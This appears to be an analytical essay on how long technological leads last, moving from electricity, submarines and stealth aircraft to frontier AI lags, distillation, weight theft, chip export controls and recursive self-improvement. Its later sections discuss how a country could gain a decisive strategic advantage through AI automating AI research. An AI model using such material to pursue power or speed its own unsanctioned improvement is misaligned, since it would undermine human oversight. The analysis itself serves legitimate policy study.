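- Part of it is indirect, because the technology also makes the factories that supply the armed forces more productive.

People once expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1889 one journal predicted engines that would give soldiers electric shocks, and in 1911 another described invisible currents that would blow up the enemy's ammunition. Electricity instead gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways to aim and fire guns. HMS *Dreadnought*'s big guns were effective at long range partly because electrical instruments and communications let officers control them from one place.

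Military uses of electricity spread slowly. The British navy first fired guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half its battle fleet had director firing, in which one officer aims and fires all the main guns together. The navy put radio on its ships in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but the radios worked badly, and the German air force was not fully equipped with them until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

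The indirect effect was largest in the Second World War, when electrified American factories built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Armed forces could not electrify by themselves, because civilian industry had most of the money, skill and equipment. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had built its coastal forts to run on direct current, but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian power companies had done so.

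Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia, which was also a great power but had a much weaker electrical industry. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per head as Britain had in 1910. The Russian military tried hard to make up for this by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising domestic firms, and it did well in a few areas. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it was the first to jam enemy radio in battle. But Russia still had to import transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off the supply.

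The result was clearest at Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encipher their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and Ding and Dafoe rate the best Russian classes as equal to any abroad. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic during the war, while Russia's Bars class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917. Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. Russia also launched the first submarine that could lay mines, the *Krab*, in 1912.

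Ding and Dafoe include submarines in their study to rule out other explanations for Russia's failure to electrify its forces. If the cause had been poverty or officers' dislike of new technology, Russia should have done badly with submarines too, but it did not. They conclude that submarines needed only a small group of specialists, which a determined navy could train, whereas electrification needed a whole industry.

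The evidence about electricity is stronger than the evidence about submarines. Britain sent only a small flotilla to the Baltic, far from its own ports, so the number of ships sunk there doesn't show how the two navies compared. Ding and Dafoe note in a footnote that Russian submarines suffered because they depended on German engines, so even a narrow technology relied to some extent on a broader industry. The Russian defeat at Tannenberg had other causes too, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of relying on a single case.

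If they are right, narrow technologies give an advantage sooner, but rivals can copy them more easily. A poor country can concentrate its best people on one weapon, as Stalin did with the bomb, but it can't quickly create an electrical industry. A lead in using a general-purpose technology may therefore last longer. Between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers, the United States still had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan.

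### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), however, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that narrow military technologies have become too complex for rivals to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows even faster than the number of parts.

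In the early twentieth century, an industrial country could copy a weapon with its existing factories. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Today the makers of military aircraft engines use machine tools more precise than any civilian firm needs.

In the past, an imitator could also learn most of what it needed by studying a design or taking a weapon apart. Gilli and Gilli argue that much of the knowledge is now tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also divided among many people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so no single defector could explain how to build one. Even the United States has had trouble reproducing its own technology. When it needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, few records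 existed and almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two countries that tried to catch up with a leader. Germany matched HMS *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and obstructed German research on turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets each hit with a little over 2 percent of their shells. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with fast-growing budgets and much stolen data, but Gilli and Gilli judged that its aircraft was still inferior twenty years later. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), their reply to a critic, adds that China was also behind in aerospace software and jet engines, where reliability matters because a single-engine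 fighter can't tolerate even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure.

The two cases differ in starting point as well as complexity. Germany in 1906 was already a leader in steel and chemicals, and its navy made good use of both, whereas China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet aircraft designs. Some of China's delay may reflect how far behind it started. The evidence ends in 2018. The critic, Robert Farley, also points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law help to keep China behind. Governments would have less need of these measures if complexity alone were enough to prevent copying.

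Gilli and Gilli also cite Soviet submarines. The Walker spy ring gave the Soviets information about American propellers, but the Soviets could not make such propellers without better milling machines. The need for better machines applied only to the last step in making Soviet submarines quieter, the Akula's propeller.

Even so, their argument exposes a gap in the idea that narrow technologies are easy to copy. A technology can have a narrow use and still need a broad range of skills to build. Early submarines and stealth aircraft both have narrow uses, but an early submarine needed few specialists, while a stealth aircraft needs experts in radar, materials, engines and software who have worked together for years. Russia could copy the first kind of weapon with a small group of engineers. The long American leads in stealth and quiet submarines suggest the second kind is much harder to copy.

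### Money and organisational change

Building a weapon is only part of adopting it. Horowitz (2018) summarises his "adoption capacity" theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The theory explains how quickly a military innovation spreads to other countries by how much money and organisational change it requires. The cost depends on the innovation's unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational difficulty depends on whether the innovation changes what a force regards as its main job, or threatens the status of its leading members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

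The aircraft carrier shows why organisation matters. The British navy invented it in 1918 but did not benefit most from it, because it saw the carrier mainly as a way to help battleships, whose gunners needed aircraft to spot targets. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by using carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own.

A high cost lengthens a lead by keeping rivals out, but a rich country can pay it and still turn the technology into an advantage quickly. The need for organisational change also slows rivals, but it slows the country that goes first as well. A rich first mover therefore gains most from a technology that is very expensive but requires almost no organisational change, and the atomic bomb came close to this. Even so, the American lead lasted only four years, because Stalin was willing to pay for a Soviet bomb.

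Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about which technologies spread to rivals fastest. He expects technologies driven by civilian industry to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, and those that come only from military research, such as stealth, to be harder to copy. Ding and Dafoe reply that having one electric generator does not mean an army has electrified. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since any country could buy a generator in 1900 but few could build an army around electrical equipment. Horowitz's theory allows for this because he considers organisation so important.

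### Secrecy, scarce inputs and countermeasures

Secrecy matters most when an enemy who learned of a technology could easily counter it, as Germany could have done by changing its ciphers. It mattered less for quiet submarines, because even if the Soviets knew the method, they also needed shipyards that could apply it.

Controlling scarce materials protected a country's lead less than governments hoped. Groves bought up uranium abroad, but the ore turned out to be plentiful in many countries. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade cut off this supply, but German chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, which kept the German army fighting.

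A shortage gives a country an advantage over a rival only if it takes effect before the rival finds another supply or develops a substitute. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre required for American missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Other suppliers and materials existed, but approving them would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so officials arranged to keep Avtex open.

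The Avtex case comes from an earlier article in which Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which goods and technologies a government should treat as strategic. They answer with a formula:

*Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation*

Importance is the value of the asset to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision, which therefore invests too little or takes too much risk. Nationalisation here means how far the externality helps or harms one country without also affecting its rivals, not state ownership. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the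 top of government. Ding and Dafoe say the same of various missiles, which America's rivals have matched. This limits Gilli and Gilli's argument, since it means that not every modern weapon is hard to copy.

They describe three ways in which an externality can arise:

- Cumulative: experience or scale gives those already in the field a growing advantage. Stealth fighters and aircraft engines are examples.
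- Infrastructure: the benefits spread across the economy or the armed forces, so no single firm or service has enough reason to pay for them. Electricity and wartime radar are examples.
- Dependency: the country relies on a few suppliers who could stop supplying it, as Germany did with nitrates.

The longest leads fit the cumulative category well, because a rival can steal a design but not decades of experience. Ding and Dafoe group radar with electricity because many parts of the armed forces had to share it. The German navy had been developing radar since the early 1930s without telling the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters went up to meet them.

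Military computing had a similar problem. By the mid-1980s American weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to make everyone use a new language called Ada, but the office in charge never had a budget above $7 million. Ada also cut the armed forces off from civilian software, which was improving faster.

Ding and Dafoe's formula does not measure whether being first gives an advantage. They note that nuclear weapons may score low on externality because governments already take the weapons' full effects into account. The bomb was so powerful that it was obvious the state should pay for it. A technology like software can need more government help because no single military service gains enough to push for it.

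### One invention, two kinds of use

The same discovery can have both narrow and general uses. Fission produced a weapon that the United States could use within weeks of testing it. It also produced power stations, which were slow to build and gave no country a comparable advantage for being first. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened the first large one in 1956. France began its main building programme much later and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Reactors also powered submarines such as *Nautilus*, although Ding and Dafoe describe the military uses of fission as limited to weapons.

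Electronic computing also shows that the advantage of being first depends on how an invention is used as well as on the invention itself. Colossus was useful to the codebreakers within months of starting work because its builders knew exactly which calculation they wanted, the messages were already coming in, and only a few people had to act on the results. General-purpose computers used similar electronics, but businesses needed decades to write the software, train staff and reorganise their work.

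A general-purpose technology can give a country a valuable lead in one of its uses. Ding and Dafoe count radar as a late military application of electricity, which became important about fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Although Germany had one of the world's strongest electrical industries, and no country could have kept electricity from it, its U-boats spent months without a receiver that could detect ten-centimetre radar.

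## Why might frontier AI follow the pattern of electricity?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The argument that it will follow the pattern of electricity is that no country can keep the best AI to itself for long, and that the benefits will come slowly, as firms and armed forces learn to use AI widely. If both are true, AI has a short lead time and a long conversion time, and building the best model first will bring a country little lasting power.

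### Who makes the argument

Ding expects AI to be the next general-purpose technology, partly because machine-learning patents draw citations from a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents do. In an interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, he suggested a simpler test, noting that advances in AI are changing the car industry much more than advances in cars are changing AI.

Ding made both parts of the argument on The New Bazaar podcast, in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). In fields as broad as AI or electricity, he said, "no one country is going to be able to monopolize innovation", and AI will take "multiple decades" to have a significant effect on the economy. He therefore thinks the United States should worry less about keeping its discoveries from China and more about training people to apply them. By his measure, the United States is well ahead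 in its capacity to train them. In 2020–21, 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 Chinese universities. Ding required only one such researcher because he wanted to show how many places could train ordinary AI engineers, but publishing research is an odd measure of that, and the count is now several years old.

Ding says the main objection he hears from national security officials is that AI may start to improve itself. Progress would then speed up suddenly and give the leader something like a hundred million programmers to carry out cyberattacks. He replies that people would still have to monitor and deploy these systems, and organisations would still have to adapt. But he doesn't claim to be sure, and compares everyone in the debate to monkeys throwing darts. He says his view comes from history, while his opponents'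 view comes from what they see inside AI companies. His reply is more convincing for the economy than for war, since AI programmers could attack a rival without waiting for factories to reorganise.

Ding and Dafoe apply the argument to armed forces, where they expect AI to matter less through autonomous weapons than through communications, intelligence, logistics and more efficient factories. Current AI began with breakthroughs in the early 2010s in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they write, its full military effect could take until around the 2050s. They add in a footnote that this delay may have become shorter with each general-purpose technology, and they acknowledge that some AI systems can act on their own, which electricity never could. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 instead would move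 the date to the 2060s. The estimate is more useful as a warning against expecting quick results than as a forecast.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz described AI as an "enabler", like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He expected civilian technologies to spread to rivals quickly, so he thought the first country to use AI in its armed forces might gain little. The gain could be larger if the most important military uses came from military research with no civilian equivalent, or if computing power became so expensive that only the richest countries and companies could afford the best AI.

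He was writing about narrow AI, systems that each do one task, such as playing the board game Go. Today's models do many tasks, which makes them more like electricity. But his second exception has also become more plausible, because the cost of computing has grown so much.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the benefits of AI should come slowly. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve within months, but a product also has to be reliable, and people have to change how they work before it helps them. One of their examples is a program from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well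 in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades in work where mistakes are dangerous. This is convincing for hospitals and power grids but less so for software, because programmers can immediately test the code an AI model writes and often don't need anyone's permission to use it. If AI brings benefits quickly anywhere, software is a likely place.

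### Has anyone kept the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. (A model can also lose first place to a newer one from the same firm, so a firm may lead for longer than any of its models.)

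Although different firms have taken the lead in AI, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Ding said that no country would have the only frontier firms, but by this measure the United States has had them for several years. His argument can still hold, because it only requires that rivals never wait long for something nearly as good, and Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average.

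A government does not have to build its own model, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed models, which firms keep on their own computers, by only a few months. Epoch AI has measured this lag twice, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

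| Comparison | Average lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware, from Mozilla |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

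For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the time since those dates to get the lag. This method favors open-weight models because they count as having caught up even if their scores are slightly lower. If their scores have to be higher, the lag is six months.

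The stricter figure is probably closer to the truth. The open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other measurements give similar results. The British government's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, found that most open-weight models were two to six months behind on the day they came out, according to a Japanese summary (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). The lag then grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. On release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, matched a closed model that was 64 days old. It was still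 the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, when the lag had reached 93 days.

The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed, then partly reopened. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's figures for how far open-weight models trailed across leading tests. The gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model. By July 2026 it had grown back to 3.3 points because closed models had become better at reasoning.

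### The models nobody can measure

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers train them with the public tests in mind. Leading firms also do not always release their best models, and outsiders cannot score the ones they hold back. If an American firm used a model internally for six months before releasing it, its real lead could be about six months longer than the index shows.

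Firms also release some models to only a few customers. OpenAI has limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Chinese firms may be holding models back too, so the full gap between American and Chinese models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones. But American firms have more computing power for building models they don't sell.

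If the benefits of AI come from wide use, keeping a model secret means giving up revenue from customers and productivity gains in other industries. Britain gave up similar benefits when it hid Colossus after the war. A secret model could still be worthwhile for a firm or government that needed it for one valuable purpose.

### How a lead leaks

Published research is the simplest way for rivals to catch up. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in a public paper in 2017. Even a partial description can be enough. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026).

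Sometimes rivals only need to know that a thing can be done. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but several other firms built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed rivals that an atomic bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union then had to build an industry to make one, which took four years.

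Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs or gossip. This helps the leaders as well as the followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

Distillation probably helps followers more. A firm sends a leading model a very large number of questions through the model's ordinary paid service, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. About 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into other models.

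How well distillation works depends on the size of the model that learns. R1 scored 80 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled model of nearly the same size scored 73 percent, but one with about a twentieth as many parameters in use scored 29 percent. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the subjects their makers had in mind, and a model still needs a lot of trial and error of its own to become good at reasoning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a firm get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Outsiders also can't distill a model they can't query.

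The last route is theft of the weights. A model's weights are a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it would fit on one ordinary hard disk. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Firms guard their best closed models much more carefully, but it is hard to tell how well this works, because a thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

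Stolen model weights are more useful than stolen plans for a stealth fighter, because the thief has a finished product and does not need the engineers who made it. But the thief gets only one model, which will soon be out of date, and still needs powerful chips to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more for serving it to users.

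### Scarce chips

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. Firms need these chips to train and run models and to test new ideas, and AI companies use most of their computing power on experiments. A firm that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

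Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot quickly make enough advanced chips. The outlook after that is much less certain. Chinese firms can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and China's own chip industry may catch up. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening.

The Soviets could mine uranium, but making advanced chips requires machines and skills that only a handful of firms have. The export controls may therefore hold for longer than Groves's attempt to buy up the world's ore, though their effect so far is hard to judge. China's lag of seven months after years of controls could mean that the controls have failed, or that China would have caught up completely without them.

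The first part of the argument is mostly right. No country can expect to have a given level of AI to itself for more than about a year, unless the most important models stay secret or chips become a much tighter bottleneck. But a country can stay several months ahead for years, as the United States has done.

### Are firms benefiting yet?

In the US Census Bureau's regular surveys, the share of American firms that report using AI has more than doubled since 2023. This is quick growth, but a firm can answer yes even if it uses AI very little, just as a factory with a few electric lamps in 1900 could have said that it used electricity.

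Mozilla found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI models and 57 percent used open ones, according to Business Standard. But these figures don't measure whether AI has made the firms more productive. Some may have added AI without changing how they work, as early factories did with electric motors. It may also be too soon to see gains, since firms that adopted AI this year have paid for it but not yet gotten much in return.

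Software is a harder test for the theory because AI should help there soonest. AI models can now write a lot of code, but somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

If those steps are the main bottleneck, much faster coding may do little to improve the final result, which would support Ding's reply on self-improving AI. But some gains will be hard to count, because a programmer who uses AI to fix bugs or write a tool for one office may never release anything.

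Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers shows that many who use AI models have not put them into production, meaning real use by customers or staff. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), 79 percent of the developers used open-weight models, but only 51 percent of those users had put one into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Mozilla thinks missing tools and a lack of trust explain most of the difference. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a reason to blame something other than their quality, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many projects fail.

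### Faster than electricity

The best evidence against the comparison with electricity is how quickly people have taken up AI. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, almost forty years after the first central power station opened. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic was selling AI at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. It also argues that the latest open-weight models can do many of the programming jobs that brought in this money, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

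One reason for the difference is that power companies had to run wires to every building, while AI firms sell to people who already have computers and an internet connection. Another is that AI has become much cheaper. Mozilla estimates that running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about 40 cents now.

But quick adoption does not always raise productivity quickly. Electric lighting was an obvious improvement, as Ding told The Wire China, but it came long before the largest gains in productivity. Asking ChatGPT to draft a letter may turn out to be AI's equivalent of the light bulb. Customers probably would not spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI if it did not benefit them, so large productivity gains are unlikely to take fifty years. But they will probably take more than a few years, because many firms still have to reorganise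 around AI.

If AI transformed the economy five times as fast as electricity did, it would take eight to ten years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but still more than ten times as long as China's average lag of seven months. Rapid revenue growth is therefore not enough to make AI an exception to Ding's theory. The benefits would have to arrive within months, as they did with ten-centimetre radar.

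A country that stays seven months ahead for ten years is in a better position than one whose lead disappears, because its firms always have slightly better tools. How much those tools are worth depends on the work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Yet on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue between May and September 2025. Many customers will evidently pay a high price for the best models, and most of that money goes to American firms. But those firms sell to most of the world, so a company in Germany or India can use the same model on the same day as one in Ohio.

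## Could the first country to build far more capable AI pull decisively ahead?

A lead of a few months would be worth much more if AI models took over the work of improving AI. The leading country could use its best models to build better ones, and a rival seven months behind might soon face weapons it would have needed decades to develop. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world, which is far more than even the American nuclear monopoly provided.

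### How a small lead could grow

The argument has four steps:

1. AI models learn to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Firms run huge numbers of copies of these models, so AI improves faster.
3. The leading country reaches this stage first, and its lead grows.
4. It uses the lead to build weapons or expand its industry before anyone catches up.

Bostrom was thinking mainly of a single project. According to the summary of his chapter in Katja Grace's guide, a rival project could begin its own rapid improvement only slightly later than the leader and still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans.

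In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner applies the idea to countries, writing that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. If progress became fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive, because AI could go from roughly as capable as humans to far more capable in that time.

The research group Forethought is more concerned with the pace of change than with which country pulls ahead. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Such fast progress alone would not favour any country, since all countries might advance together.

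Christiano argues in Grace's guide that a small group with a technical edge usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong argument against the idea that one company could take over the world, but a weaker one against the idea that the United States could, because it already produces about a quarter of the world's output. If American productivity tripled and nobody else's rose, the United States would produce as much as all other countries combined.

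### The arithmetic of a head start

Whether a gap widens depends on how the leader's capability grows. If the leader's capability in month *t* is *C*(*t*), and a follower reaches each level *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of *C*(*t*) / *C*(*t* − *L*).

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower stays *L* months behind, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, for example, the leader is always twice as capable. Its relative lead doesn't grow, even as both countries improve enormously.

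Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability then follows the curve

*C*(*t*) = *k* / (*T* − *t*)

where *k* is a constant and *T* is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. With twelve months to go, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. The leader is ahead by a factor of

(*T* − *t* + *L*) / (*T* − *t*)

For a follower four months behind, the two kinds of growth give these results:

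| Months before *T* | Leader's advantage, steady doubling | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |

The lead widens almost entirely just before the curve reaches infinity, and no real process follows such a curve that far. If growth stopped accelerating a year before that point and then continued at a steady rate, the leader would never be more than about 40 percent ahead.

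In both cases the follower reaches the leader's present level four months later. Acceleration therefore doesn't lengthen the lead time. It lets the leader achieve more during those four months, but only in work that speeds up along with the AI.

The gap could also widen without this kind of curve, if the leader's models sped up its own research but not its rival's. If the leader's doubling time fell to two months while the rival's stayed at four, a twofold advantage would become sixteenfold in a year. The leader would have to keep its best models to itself, because a rival that could use or steal them would speed up too.

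### When does the loop sustain itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not. ("Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI building better AI, which then does the same.) Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

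The outcome depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop, which is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and staff and chips stay the same.

- Below 1 percent, the growth rate falls over time and the process fizzles out.
- At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential.
- Above 1 percent, growth keeps accelerating without any more people or chips.

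The accelerating curve in the table corresponds to 2 percent. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

To estimate the value for AI, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

*return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1*

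They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

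A loop of 0.6, in which each improvement leads to 0.6 of another, can still speed up research considerably. The 0.6 leads to a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original improvement. In this model, progress in algorithms could become more than twice as fast and still depend on a growing supply of chips and researchers.

The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency, counted across the whole training process, improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. They think the gain from each point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

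### Is AI research already speeding up?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. By this definition Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

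Such an index has no standard method, and Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of tasks done by AI also doesn't measure speed, because a firm could hand a quarter of its work to AI and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

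METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, later arrived at a higher figure after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff over eleven weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

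METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it called that number very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such doubts, it estimated the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

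Other researchers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead.

The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the only change was one jump, at Claude Mythos. A rival government relying on public scores might therefore be slow to notice that it was falling behind.

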